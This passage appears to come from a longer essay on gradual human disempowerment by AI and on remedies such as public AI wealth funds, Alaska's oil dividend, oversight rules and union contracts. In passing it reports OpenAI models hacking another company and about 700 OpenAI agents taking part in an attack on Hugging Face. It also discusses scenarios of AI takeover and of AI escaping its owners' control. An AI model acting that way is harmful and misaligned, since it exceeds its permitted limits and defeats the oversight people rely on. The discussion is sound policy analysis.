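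Another commenter made a more useful objection. If AI were strongly aligned with its owners, the owners would be like aristocrats whose industrialists and workers were all devoted to making them richer. The Duke of Bridgewater's engineers wanted wages and had careers of their own, and a manufacturer who rented the Duke's land kept the profit. Obedient AI would keep nothing for itself, so much of Millidge's argument applies only to AI systems that own things or act independently. He acknowledges that companies have little direct reason to build such systems when they could build obedient ones, but he expects them to appear anyway, through mistakes, malice, or competition that slowly pushes companies to give AI more autonomy.

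The people who defeated the aristocrats were mostly richer industrialists and newly enfranchised voters. A Marxist would call that a class conflict that ended with a new ruling class. The case shows that owning most of today's capital doesn't guarantee keeping power, so shareholders in oil companies or supermarkets might lose power to the owners of data centers. It is much weaker evidence about whether all human owners would lose power to machines.

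It does help explain why a ruling group might fail to protect itself. As one commenter noted, many individual aristocrats gained from the changes that weakened the aristocracy as a whole. A lord who let a railway company build across his estate got a good price for the land, regardless of how the railways affected other lords. Krueger's bargain works the same way, since each owner who accepts it is better off for a while.

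### How kings lost their power

Kulveit's preferred analogy is the British monarchy. In the thirteenth century, the king had a say in setting customs duties and could spend the money. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has practically no control over the duties it collects or how the money is spent. AI-run institutions might likewise collect money in people's names without letting them decide what to do with it.

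A critic replied that kings had not lost power through a smooth, subtle process. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded in 1649. James II lost his throne in 1688, and his successors accepted strict limits on their power. After Louis XVI was executed in France, the critic argued, British kings found it wise to give up the power they had left. The equivalent for AI would be machines seizing some countries by force and others then surrendering peacefully, which looks like the traditional idea of an AI takeover rather than gradual disempowerment.

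The critic is right about the seventeenth century but overstates the role of violence afterward. No British monarch has refused to approve a law since 1708. In 1760 George III handed the income from the Crown's lands to Parliament in exchange for a fixed allowance. William IV dismissed a government in 1834, but its opponents couldn't win a majority, and it was back in office within five months. Nobody had to threaten his life. Force settled whether Parliament could overrule the king, and then a long series of small changes settled how much he could still do. (The critic also blames the king for the taxes that led to the American Revolution, but Parliament had imposed them.)

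The critic allowed that culture may have played a part too. Most of the best writers were not aristocrats, so the French court read Voltaire even though he attacked its privileges. AI could have the same advantage if it produced nearly everything people read and watched. But the court tolerated Voltaire because witty writers were scarce. If AI made good writing abundant, people who wanted to stay in charge could buy plenty that agreed with them. The critic thinks that even if supporters of human control paid for only 1 percent of what AI wrote, that 1 percent might be as engaging as the rest.

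Another participant noted that medieval kings had never been as powerful as they claimed. They depended on wealthy nobles, who accepted a king partly because his court could settle their disputes and might remove him if he became too unpopular. This suggests a more general explanation, that kings lost power to people they couldn't rule without, first nobles and later taxpayers and their representatives in Parliament. An owner of obedient AI wouldn't have to rely on such people, but one who depended on AI with its own aims would be in much the same position as Charles I was with Parliament.

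### What recent writers expect

Much of the recent writing on wealth after full automation assumes that human owners stay in charge. Trammell worries that their control would become too secure. Large fortunes have tended not to last, because wars and other shocks have destroyed them and heirs haven't managed them as their ancestors would have wished. AI could change this by making the world more stable and by letting people live indefinitely or control what happens to their money after they die. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to bring in foreign machinery and expertise that make their workers more productive. Trammell concludes that unless the rich become unusually generous, little except a steeply progressive global tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme.

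The Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers a future where a few immortal trillionaires control most of space's resources forever. It quotes another blog, which describes the best case as "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". In that future, everyone lives well, but people without capital have no chance of affecting the wider world. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that AI would make people who already have power more effective and harder to remove. But its author added a note saying that inequality between people was not the main concern. The essay is also about humanity's collective position, and it counts factories and data centers as capital, as well as money.

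These writers describe what would happen if property rights survived, but none of them shows that those rights would survive. Duvenaud is more doubtful. He told Wiblin that it would be very scary to be a "useless head of state" in a machine economy that nobody understood and that was hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's. But he thinks the most likely outcome is that gradual disempowerment gets partway, and then engineers fail to align AI or a faster takeover interrupts it. His forecast is closer to Davidson's view than their argument suggests, since both expect owners to lose power mainly if AI is misaligned.

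### When owners would keep their power

Owners would keep their power if their AI obeyed them. Besides completing its tasks, it would have to tell them honestly what their companies were doing, including things they couldn't check and might not want to hear. The case Chris Dillow cites, in which OpenAI models hacked another company, suggests that developers can't yet rely on such obedience. The same condition would apply if the owner were a government or a public fund.

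Owners also need someone to enforce their property rights, and some depend on the law for this more than others. A billionaire who controls data centers and armed drones might be able to defend them without a court, while a retired teacher with shares in a pension fund depends completely on the law. Trammell and Ho warn that in a world of self-replicating autonomous drones, the wealthiest might easily use their resources to gain undue political influence. The winners could therefore be a much smaller group than today's owners of capital, and might include officials and executives who own little but can give orders to AI.

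Finally, owners stay in control only if competition doesn't force them to hand over decisions they can't take back. An owner can delegate almost everything and stay in control, as long as replacing the AI remains a real option. If a company would go bankrupt within a week of switching its AI off, the right to do so gives its owner little control. Marx's capitalists are under similar pressure from competition, and an article in the technology magazine Logic describes capitalism as a way of organizing societies "for the purpose of making capital move". On this view, owners command workers but not the system as a whole, so if they lost control to AI-run firms, that could be a continuation of capitalism as well as a defeat of humans by machines.

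Obedience matters most because it makes the other two conditions much easier to meet. Owners with cheap, obedient AI could use it to guard their property, and competition would give them no reason to switch to anything less obedient. If their AI didn't obey them, they could have perfect legal title and still find that nobody carried out their instructions. A socialist who expects AI companies to succeed in making their systems obedient should therefore worry mainly about who gives the orders, while one who expects them to fail has reason to fear the AI systems as well as the owners.

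## Remedies that change who owns AI and its income

If AI obeys its owners, one way to protect everyone else is to make them owners too. In 2026 this idea had supporters among socialists, in the White House and at AI companies. Their proposals differ mainly in whether people would receive only money or also a say in what the companies do.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has made the most detailed of these proposals. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on June 18, 2026, would make every company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales give half of its shares to a public fund. The bill would cover developers of large models, data centers, and makers of AI chips and advanced robots, so the public would also own part of the country's computing power. Companies that also do other business would first have to split off their AI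 operations.

The companies would pay in new shares, so they would lose no cash. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, leaving its existing shareholders with half of the company. If the company later gave employees 10 million new shares, it would owe the fund 10 million more. The fund would also get half of every class of shares, which matters because founders often control companies through a special class with extra votes.

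Senator Sanders's office estimates in its announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But Sanders also wants the same 5 percent to help pay for health care, education and housing, so people would get the full amount only if none of it went to these. The source of the cash is also unclear. Many AI companies pay small dividends or none, and the bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the fund might have to use its shareholder votes to make the companies pay more.

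A commission of seven people, one of them representing labor, would cast those votes and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, this goes much further than the public stakes that interest President Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman. With half the votes, the commission could block a decision but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

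Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down. If companies automate partly because their rivals do, an owner with half the votes in all of them could try to make them slow down together. But the bill forbids the commission from voting its shares to coordinate how rival companies compete. This would protect customers from price-fixing, but it would probably also rule out a joint slowdown.

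Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, but reported that some people in the AI industry supported some kind of public benefit from AI profits.

### Shares and checks

Two weeks before Sanders introduced his bill, Trump said of the public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Vice President JD Vance said that Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution usually means giving people assets in advance, so that the government has less to tax and pay out later.

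In 2025 Congress created a small scheme of this kind, called "Trump accounts". The government deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 through 2028 and invests it in funds that hold a broad range of American stocks. If the money grows by 7 percent a year, a child will have about $3,400 at 18, and a yearly income of 5 percent of that would be $170. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, so children with rich parents will have far more.

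Sanders's bill quotes AI companies' own proposals in its support. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Anthropic has proposed one that would also "shape the sector's behavior". Elon Musk wants the federal government to send out checks for a "universal HIGH INCOME", a basic income large enough to live on well, but the quoted statement gives no amount.

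Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want the state as a shareholder to protect themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. The worry about regulation is reasonable. If a new safety rule reduced the value of Sanders's fund by 10 percent, the public would be $700 billion poorer on paper, and each person's payment could fall by about $100. Voters might then oppose the rule for the same reason shareholders do. The bill bars the commission from using the fund to rescue failing AI companies, but it can't remove this conflict of interest.

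Many writers on the left want more than cash payments. An article in Jacobin warns that technology companies favor a basic income just large enough to survive on, which would replace existing welfare programs and leave people to buy services privately. In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, Paolo Natali argues that displaced workers should own the capital that replaced them, because cash payments can replace their wages but not the identity that came with the work. He thinks these workers will find it hard to unionize, since their jobs disappear before they come to see themselves as a class. But if only displaced workers became owners, young people whom companies never hired would get nothing, even though they seem to be among the first to lose out.

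### Spreading AI instead of nationalizing it

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine accept much of this diagnosis but distrust the state as an owner. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they expect AI to give governments and companies an income like oil revenue, which would let them neglect ordinary people. They think putting AI under one national authority would make this worse, and they point to the Soviet Union, where the state was supposed to take over production and then wither away, but instead gave Stalin enormous power.

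Their plan has three parts: avert, diffuse and democratize. Averting means preventing AI catastrophes with technical defenses, such as screening orders for dangerous DNA and rewriting insecure software. This would also give governments one less reason to take control of AI in an emergency.

Drago and Laine would then spread AI as widely as possible. They hope that, for some years, tools that help people work could keep more people useful than systems that replace workers would. Cheap open models, privately held data and affordable computing hardware could let small businesses compete with the large AI companies. Later, each person might have AI agents that understood their aims in detail and earned money for them. The government would tax people's income, so it would still depend on taxpayers. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

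This is a clever answer to the problem of states that depend on rents, but the agents might not earn much. Competition would push their earnings down toward the cost of computing, as Tom Davidson expects for AI wages in general. An owner would keep a good income only by supplying something scarce, such as land, chips, data or personal judgment. Drago and Laine expect people's judgment and local knowledge to remain valuable for a while.

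Drago and Laine's third step is to strengthen democracy through campaign finance reform, anticorruption laws and faster courts. If many people lost their economic value, the government could create a sovereign wealth fund that had to pay a set percentage directly to citizens, or the constitution could require the government to meet everyone's basic needs. They don't think such rules would be stable by themselves, because governments would have less and less reason to keep them.

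### How redistribution can shift the burden

Kulveit and colleagues turn this doubt into a more general objection. Suppose AI takes over most work, and the government taxes the AI companies to support everyone else. People would have less reason to worry about how the economy treated them, but they would depend more on a state that had also lost much of its need for them. They call this shifting the burden. Citizens would lose economic influence over the state, which would gain "economic leverage over humans".

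A worker who pays $10,000 a year in tax costs the government that amount by emigrating, while someone who lives on a $20,000 state payment saves it $20,000 by leaving. The government can also threaten to stop the payment. It might not even need to threaten, because a rule that only people without criminal records qualify would make many recipients hesitate to join an illegal protest.

This leverage grows with the size of the payment. Most Americans could lose Sanders's initial dividend of $1,000 a year and still pay their rent, so controlling it would give a government little power over them. To pay everyone $20,000, the fund would have to be almost 20 times larger, and many people would then depend on the payment to live. The objection is therefore most serious when redistribution is generous enough to solve the problem of income.

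People might still be worse off without the payments. Someone with no job, savings or state support would have to rely on charity or on an AI company, which might be harder to influence than a government. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest taxing AI revenues to redistribute the money and subsidize human work in important sectors. They expect such limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will have strong reasons to get around them and countries that refuse to adopt them may grow faster.

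### Would a public owner listen?

The left's best reply is that receiving money from production differs from controlling it. Jacobin's article argues that if workers owned their firms through cooperatives, or indirectly through state enterprises, "the community could decide for itself how to use AI", and how fast. A public owner could, for example, keep people in charge of power stations and food supplies even where machines would be cheaper. People could use that control to preserve some of their leverage, which they couldn't do with a monthly check.

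This answers the objection only if the public can control the owner. Workers in communist Poland and citizens of many oil states had little say over industries that officially belonged to the public. Democratic socialists want free elections, which those countries lacked. But the left has often argued that working people won the vote because others needed their labor or military service. On that theory, socialists can't assume that elections will keep restraining the state after it stops needing most of its voters.

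An independent body could own AI on the public's behalf, but it might not stay independent. Sanders's bill would let the president fire a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The law on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) contained the same protection. On June 29, 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill, the Supreme Court ruled that Trump could fire an FTC member anyway (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, Congress can no longer give this protection to members of independent agencies that exercise executive power.

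The commission's lawyers could argue that voting shares isn't an executive power, but a court might well disagree, because the commission would belong to the Treasury Department and pursue public policy. A president could then fire commissioners for how they voted. Replacements would have to come from lists that leaders in Congress drew up, but if those leaders cooperated, the president might effectively control half the votes in every large AI company. The president could end up with more power than the few billionaires whose power the measure was intended to reduce.

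Worker cooperatives would keep AI further from the government, but automation causes a problem for them too. Suppose a cooperative has 100 members and earns $5 million a year, or $50,000 each. If AI lets ten people do the work, the members can choose not to replace anyone who retires, and eventually the last ten get $500,000 each. To avoid becoming a small group of wealthy owners, the cooperative would have to admit members who don't work there, perhaps everyone in the town.

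In 1976 the economist Rudolf Meidner proposed, on behalf of Sweden's main union federation, that large companies issue new shares each year worth 20 percent of their profits to funds controlled by unions rather than the government. If a company earned 10 percent a year on its capital, the funds would own half of it after about 35 years. Business owners campaigned fiercely against the plan. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a center-right government abolished the funds soon after taking office in 1991. The unions had a great deal of leverage, because Sweden still needed its workers and most of them were union members, but even so they could not secure this kind of ownership.

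Dividing ownership among cities, states, unions and cooperatives might be safer than creating one national fund, because no single election or court ruling could transfer control of all of it. Drago and Laine would probably find this more acceptable than nationalization. It would work best if people set it up while they still had enough leverage to defend it, but it would make a coordinated slowdown harder.

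### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil wealth since 1982, and Sanders cites it as a model. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a permanent fund. The state can't spend the principal without another amendment, but it can spend the fund's income. Under a formula in state law, roughly a tenth of the income from the last five years goes to dividends, which eligible residents share equally.

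In 2016 Alaska's dividend formula produced an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of this, leaving $695.65 million, according to the Alaska Supreme Court's opinion in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000. Overriding the veto required three quarters of the legislature, or 45 of its 60 members, so the governor and 16 legislators could keep the cut in place.

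Governor Walker made the cut after oil revenue had fallen and legislators had failed to agree on a plan for a multibillion-dollar deficit, according to Bohrer (2017) in *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker’s veto of PFD funds*. He told the Associated Press (2017) that the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends.

But his way of saving money was hard on the poor. A family of four lost almost $4,000, which was 13 percent of a $30,000 income but only 1.3 percent of a $300,000 one. Alaska had abolished its personal income tax in 1980, and bringing it back could have taken more from the richer family.

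State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the money to flow to residents automatically. The court rejected this argument on August 25, 2017. Alaska's constitution generally prohibits reserving state revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted the legislature and governor to keep control of spending. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for the income coming out. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend each year, and the governor can veto it.

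The ruling shows a difficulty that any democratic fund would face. Elected officials can use the money for whatever they think voters need most, but this also lets them stop a payment that people have come to rely on. A constitutional right to the dividend would protect recipients better but give future voters less control over the budget.

Wielechowski told the Juneau Empire that he expected public anger over the cuts to galvanize Alaskans (*Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*). The following year they elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend. But the legislature has continued to set the amount through budget negotiations. For 2025 Dunleavy proposed about $3,900 per person and legislators approved $1,000, the smallest dividend in the state's history after adjusting for inflation (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025).

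Voters have had some influence over the dividend. Since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Residents received $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,702 in 2024. The payment rose again in 2026, from $1,000 to $1,200, but the extra $200 came from high oil prices during the Iran war, according to the Juneau Independent (2026).

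The dividend is also only one of the state's expenses. Income from the fund now covers 50 to 60 percent of state operations. If the state can safely spend 5 percent of an $83 billion fund each year, it has a little over $4 billion, and a $1,000 dividend uses about a sixth of that. Many Alaskans may reasonably prefer spending on schools to a larger check, so the smaller dividends don't prove that the government has stopped listening to residents.

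Alaska shows that a government can halve a popular payment even when recipients have jobs, free elections and independent courts. It can't show what would happen if the state had no use for its residents, because most adults there still work. The constitution protected the principal, which made it safer than the payment. Sanders's bill has a similar weakness. His office says the bill would "guarantee" that AI's benefits improve people's lives, but the text only authorizes Congress to appropriate the 5 percent, so Congress would have to approve the money before anyone received it.

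### Who could stop the income?

The three main ways of giving people an income from AI protect them against different threats.

| | Who could stop the income? | What could recipients do? |
|---|---|---|
| State payment | The government, by cutting its budget or changing who qualifies | Vote, protest, or sue if they have a legal right to the money |
| Publicly owned fund | The government, the fund's managers, or companies that pay no dividends | Vote and protest, and press the fund to use its votes in the companies |
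| Individually held shares | Companies that pay no dividends, or a government that taxes or seizes the shares | Sell the shares, vote as shareholders, or sue to protect their property |

Shares in people's own names offer the best protection against a governor like Walker. The government can reduce everyone's payment by changing one number in a budget, but if it takes someone's shares, the owner can sue for compensation. A shareholder who dislikes a company can also sell and keep the money, whereas Alaskans can't sell their right to future dividends.

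The right to sell can also leave people with nothing. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Prices were rising fast, and many people who needed cash sold their vouchers cheaply. Over the next few years a small group of businessmen gained control of much of the country's industry. Drago and Laine cite Russia's rapid economic transition as a warning. They add that Vladimir Putin later escaped the influence of these oligarchs, so even owning a great deal of property didn't guarantee political power.

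A government could let people receive dividends but forbid them to sell their shares. The poor would then keep their shares, but nobody could sell them to raise money in an emergency or to escape a badly run company. Small shareholders also find it hard to act together, and a fund that votes for millions of people would have more influence over managers than they would have by voting separately.

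A fund also spreads the risk that particular companies fail. If the government gave each person shares in just one of the AI companies, some people would become rich and others would get nothing, whereas everyone with a claim on a national fund would share the gains and losses. But giving each person shares in many companies would spread the risk just as well, and even a diversified fund can't protect people from a government that controls it.

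Giving people enough shares to live on would also require an enormous transfer of wealth. At a return of 4 percent, someone needs $500,000 in shares to receive $20,000 a year. Giving that much to each of 340 million people would take $170 trillion, close to the total wealth of American households in 2025. AI would have to create a great deal of new wealth, or the government would have to take most of what the rich already own. People could strike for such a transfer only while they still had jobs.

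## Remedies that limit AI or organize workers

Giving people shares in AI companies could replace their wages, but it wouldn't make employers or governments need them more. Other remedies try to keep people in necessary roles, or to use their leverage to win lasting gains while they still have it. Kulveit and colleagues concentrate on the first aim and unions on the second, though a contract that guarantees jobs does some of both.

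### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They would start by measuring it. They would add AI's share of national income as a third category in official statistics, alongside labor and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, how much popular culture people still create, and how complex laws have become.

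A socialist would be suspicious of the third category, because the money that companies spend on AI services goes to other companies, not to the AI systems. "AI's share" would therefore mostly be capital's share. Knowing how much of the economy runs without workers would still be useful, but the figure would need a breakdown by owner to show who was gaining.

In August 2025 Duvenaud told Wiblin that his coauthor Deger Turan, who heads the forecasting website Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud expected the index to be very hard to build, because influence depends on what would have happened otherwise. If 70 percent of voters want a law and the legislature passes it, the voters may have caused it to pass, or they may just have agreed with someone more powerful.

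Political scientists had already tried to separate whether people get the policies they want from whether they have the power to insist on them. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to American policy. After accounting for what rich people and interest groups wanted, it found that the average citizen's preferences had almost no effect on what the government did. Other researchers objected that the middle class and the rich agree about most proposals, so the middle class usually got what it wanted anyway. That is a good defense of the claim that institutions are "fairly aligned" with people, but it doesn't show that ordinary people could insist on getting their way. An index would have to measure both this power and how well policy matches what people want.

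Duvenaud is also working on a way to test forecasts. He and Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, want to train a language model only on text from before 1930 and see how well it predicts headlines from 1940. If they find a method that works, they can use it with a current model to predict headlines from 2035. The method would be easier to trust than an expert's hunch, but no period they can test it on includes a society that stopped needing its people.

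### Limits on AI and their cost

Kulveit and colleagues propose that governments require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI may do on its own in some fields, and limit its ownership of assets. An oversight rule can fail even when everyone follows it. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every loan, and a bank gives one employee 400 AI recommendations to review in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each, so she will probably approve nearly all of them.

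Even so, the law could give her some leverage. If the bank can't legally lend without her signature, it has to stop lending when she and her colleagues go on strike. Airline pilots are a partial example. Computers do much of the flying on a modern airliner, but American rules require at least two pilots on every airline flight, so an airline whose pilots walk out has to ground its planes. In 2023, Delta's pilots won raises of 34 percent over four years. The rule is only part of the explanation, since pilots were scarce at the time and do a great deal that computers can't. But requiring a human lowers *f*, the share of output a firm can produce without its workers, whether or not the human adds much. Kulveit and colleagues propose oversight as a check on AI, but a union might value it more for the leverage it gives workers.

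Subsidies for human work, funded by a tax on AI revenues, would cost more as AI got cheaper. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year and an AI service that does the same job costs $20,000. A 50 percent tax raises the price of the service to $30,000, so the worker needs a $20,000 subsidy to compete, which is the tax from two AI services. If the cost of the service later falls to $2,000, the tax raises its price to $3,000, and the worker needs a $47,000 subsidy, which is the tax from 47 services.

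"Gradual Disempowerment" expects limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, partly because a country that enforces them may grow more slowly than its rivals. If two countries start with equal economies and one grows by 3 percent a year while the other grows by 4 percent, the slower one is about 18 percent smaller after 20 years. If the faster one grows by 8 percent instead, the slower one ends up less than two fifths its size. A country could probably keep a limit on its own for a long time if it slowed growth only slightly, but a limit that slowed growth a lot would need an international agreement.

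### Better tools for citizens

Kulveit and colleagues have more hope for measures that strengthen people directly, such as faster and more representative democratic processes. They doubt that more voting would be enough, because a direct democracy might do worse in the long run if harmful cultural changes passed directly into law. They would also require AI systems to produce work that people can understand, so that a citizen could still make sense of a court ruling or a regulation without AI.

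Kulveit and colleagues' most novel proposal is for AI delegates that represent individuals faithfully and can keep up with other AI systems. A tenant's delegate could read a 60-page lease and negotiate with the landlord's delegate. It might also find the landlord's other 300 tenants and arrange for all of them to refuse a rent increase, which would take a human organizer weeks. Kulveit and colleagues also want tools for collective bargaining. But the landlord could probably afford a better delegate, and delegates could only help people use leverage they already have, since a rent strike works only because the landlord needs the rent.

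Finally, Kulveit and colleagues call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep human values and agency in a civilization of many people and many AI systems. They say no one has a compelling picture of such a civilization yet. Socialists have offered their own picture of a future society for about two centuries, but deciding who should own things doesn't settle how the owners would control them.

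### What unions have won

In May 2023, about 11,500 film and television writers went on strike in the United States, with limits on AI among their demands. ChatGPT was five months old, and hardly any of them had lost work to it. After 148 days they won a contract under which AI can't count as a writer. Studios can't use AI-written text to reduce a writer's credit or require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if any material given to them was generated by AI. The contract also set minimum numbers of writers for most series, from three for the shortest seasons to six for seasons of 13 episodes or more.

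These minimums protect writers on each series but don't require studios to make any particular number of series. According to the writers' union, television writing jobs fell by 42 percent in the 2023–24 season. The strike and the end of the streaming boom probably caused most of the fall. Still, writers can win good terms and have fewer jobs. The contract also left open whether companies could train AI on writers' scripts, and it ran only until May 2026.

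Video game performers won a term that protects their leverage more directly. Under the agreement they reached in June 2025, after almost 11 months on strike, employers need a performer's consent to make a digital copy of his or her voice or movements, and performers can suspend that consent during a strike. Without the right to suspend consent, a company could respond to a strike by generating new lines in the strikers' own voices.

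American dockworkers bargained over machines that move containers. In June 2024 their East Coast union, the International Longshoremen's Association, broke off talks over a gate in Mobile, Alabama, that processed trucks without its members. About 45,000 dockworkers then closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October. The employers offered raises of 62 percent over six years, and the two sides settled the dispute over automation in January 2025.

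The new contract keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals. Ports may add semi-automated cranes, but they have to hire a dockworker for each one, which makes the cranes less profitable. In November 2025 the union met dockworkers' unions from other countries in Lisbon to plan joint resistance to automation.

West Coast dockworkers had taken the opposite approach in 1960. They let employers mechanize with almost no restrictions in exchange for a promise not to lay off registered workers and $29 million over five and a half years for guaranteed pay and early retirement. Shipping containers soon replaced most loading by hand, so the union had made the deal while it still had strong bargaining power. But the agreement did nothing for the young people who would otherwise have become dockworkers, much as companies today can protect their experienced programmers and stop hiring beginners.

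In all these disputes, the workers already had a union and could stop something expensive. Most American workers have no union, and many of the people whose jobs AI threatens first, such as customer service agents, have very little union power or ability to stop anything expensive.

### Using job losses to win a ban

A more ambitious plan would use workers' anger to stop frontier AI research altogether. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, developed it in response to three other philosophers, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. Those three had suggested that people worried about extinction should let AI accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred find this morally doubtful. They also think that a suitable accident might never come, or might come too late. They would use job losses instead, in roughly these steps:

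1. AI replaces many workers quickly, or workers reasonably expect it to.
2. The workers blame AI for their losses and become angry.
3. Unions in many countries coordinate, with support from business owners who also feel threatened.
4. They demand an end to frontier AI research.
5. Governments sign an international ban and go on enforcing it.

The plan depends on how fast jobs disappear. Sterri and Skjelbred think that if jobs disappear slowly, workers will treat unemployment as a personal failure to learn new skills, and governments will calm them with small concessions. Most job losses so far, such as those in call centers, have been slow.

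They accept the implication that it might be right, for a time, to speed up automation and to oppose labor protections, taxes on AI and a basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion", they write. They concede that a movement that did nothing to protect workers' jobs could not easily lead those workers in a revolt against AI. One group would have to speed up automation while another organized the workers it harmed. The plan might fail if the public learned of it, and publishing it in a journal makes that more likely.

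Cooperation between workers in different countries is more realistic in some industries than in others. Dockworkers around the world handle the same companies' ships, so they have a common opponent, as the meeting in Lisbon showed. But when a company moves a call center from Ohio to Manila, workers in Manila gain the jobs that workers in Ohio lose.

The weakest step in Sterri and Skjelbred's plan is that it requires workers to demand a ban on AI research, which unions have shown little interest in. The recent union contracts restrict how employers use AI and don't stop anyone from developing it. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that a ban on using AI at work would be temporary and would let investors keep funding research until the ban ended. People who had lost their jobs might prefer an income, retraining or a share of the profits, and politicians could offer these without negotiating a treaty.

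Unrest could also lead to a more repressive government. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that mass unemployment may lead to authoritarian rule and raise the risk of war, and that some unemployed experts might use AI to commit atrocities. Duvenaud told Wiblin that governments can tolerate civil disobedience while most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 percent of people had nothing to do but protest, he thinks a state would have to restrict protest or collapse. It would also have less to lose by restricting protest, because it would no longer need those people to move around freely and work.

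Sterri and Skjelbred consider the objection that AI could become dangerous before it replaces many workers. They answer that investors will stop paying unless AI companies sell useful products along the way, so automation should come first. The events of 2026 count against this. In *Arrêter l'IA ?* (2026), the French version of his Guardian article, Lovely reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, while mass unemployment was still only a forecast. Alarming accidents happened without anyone having to allow them on purpose, so Sterri and Skjelbred have less reason than before to prefer job losses as a warning.

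All five steps also have to succeed. If each had a 60 percent chance of succeeding once the previous ones had, the plan would have about an 8 percent chance. Sterri and Skjelbred claim only that the plan is plausible and more promising than the alternatives. That claim may be right if the alternatives are very bad, but it is a poor reason to oppose protections that would help workers now.

### Stopping the industry openly

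Lovely also wants to stop the AI companies, but he would do it by persuading the public. In his announcement of *Obsolete*, he says he first looked for moderate proposals because he didn't want readers to dismiss him as naive, but then decided that stopping was the only adequate answer to machines that can fully replace human labor. He calls his position "AI reform" and would still like companies to use the same techniques for purposes such as scientific discovery.

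In the Guardian article, Lovely says that mandatory incident reports, independent audits and legal liability would help but would not be enough. He prefers a bill that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced around the start of September 2026. The bill would suspend frontier AI development in the United States until there was a federal regulator with safety rules, and would make it a crime to try to build superintelligence. Lovely objects that it would still let companies build artificial general intelligence, which he regards as a machine for replacing human labor. He doubts that any country would vote to build one.

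The complaint is a good one if the worry is gradual disempowerment, because that argument depends only on machines doing most jobs better and more cheaply than people. But a halt to new models would leave employers with the ones they already have, and companies might spend years learning to replace more people with them. A ban on development would therefore protect people's leverage only if combined with limits on use or with union contracts.

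Lovely takes encouragement from the Nuclear Freeze, a movement of the early 1980s that called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons. He credits it with changing Ronald Reagan's mind about arms control. In the fall of 1982, nine of the ten American states that voted on freeze resolutions approved them. Reagan was reelected easily in 1984 without accepting a freeze, but in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power probably mattered at least as much as the movement.

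Duvenaud told Wiblin that nobody ever held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. That is true of the decision to build them, but the nonbinding 1982 votes on a nuclear freeze came fairly close. The freeze movement also achieved what it did without strikes. It is weaker evidence about a future in which governments need nothing from voters but their votes, since Reagan's government still depended on them for taxes and soldiers. A nuclear freeze would also have saved money, whereas a freeze on AI could be very expensive.

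Lovely's campaign would need support from people who disagree about why AI is dangerous. Jacobin's review of his book mentions an unlikely alliance between Elon Musk and the Service Employees International Union, who both supported a 2024 AI safety bill in California that the governor vetoed. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, denies that AI will exterminate humanity but thinks the idea may help the movement against big technology companies. In an interview with Patrick McKenzie, *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, Lovely cites research against the fear, common among activists, that talk of extinction will distract people from present harms. People who saw arguments about extinction became more worried about it, but no less worried about harms AI does today.

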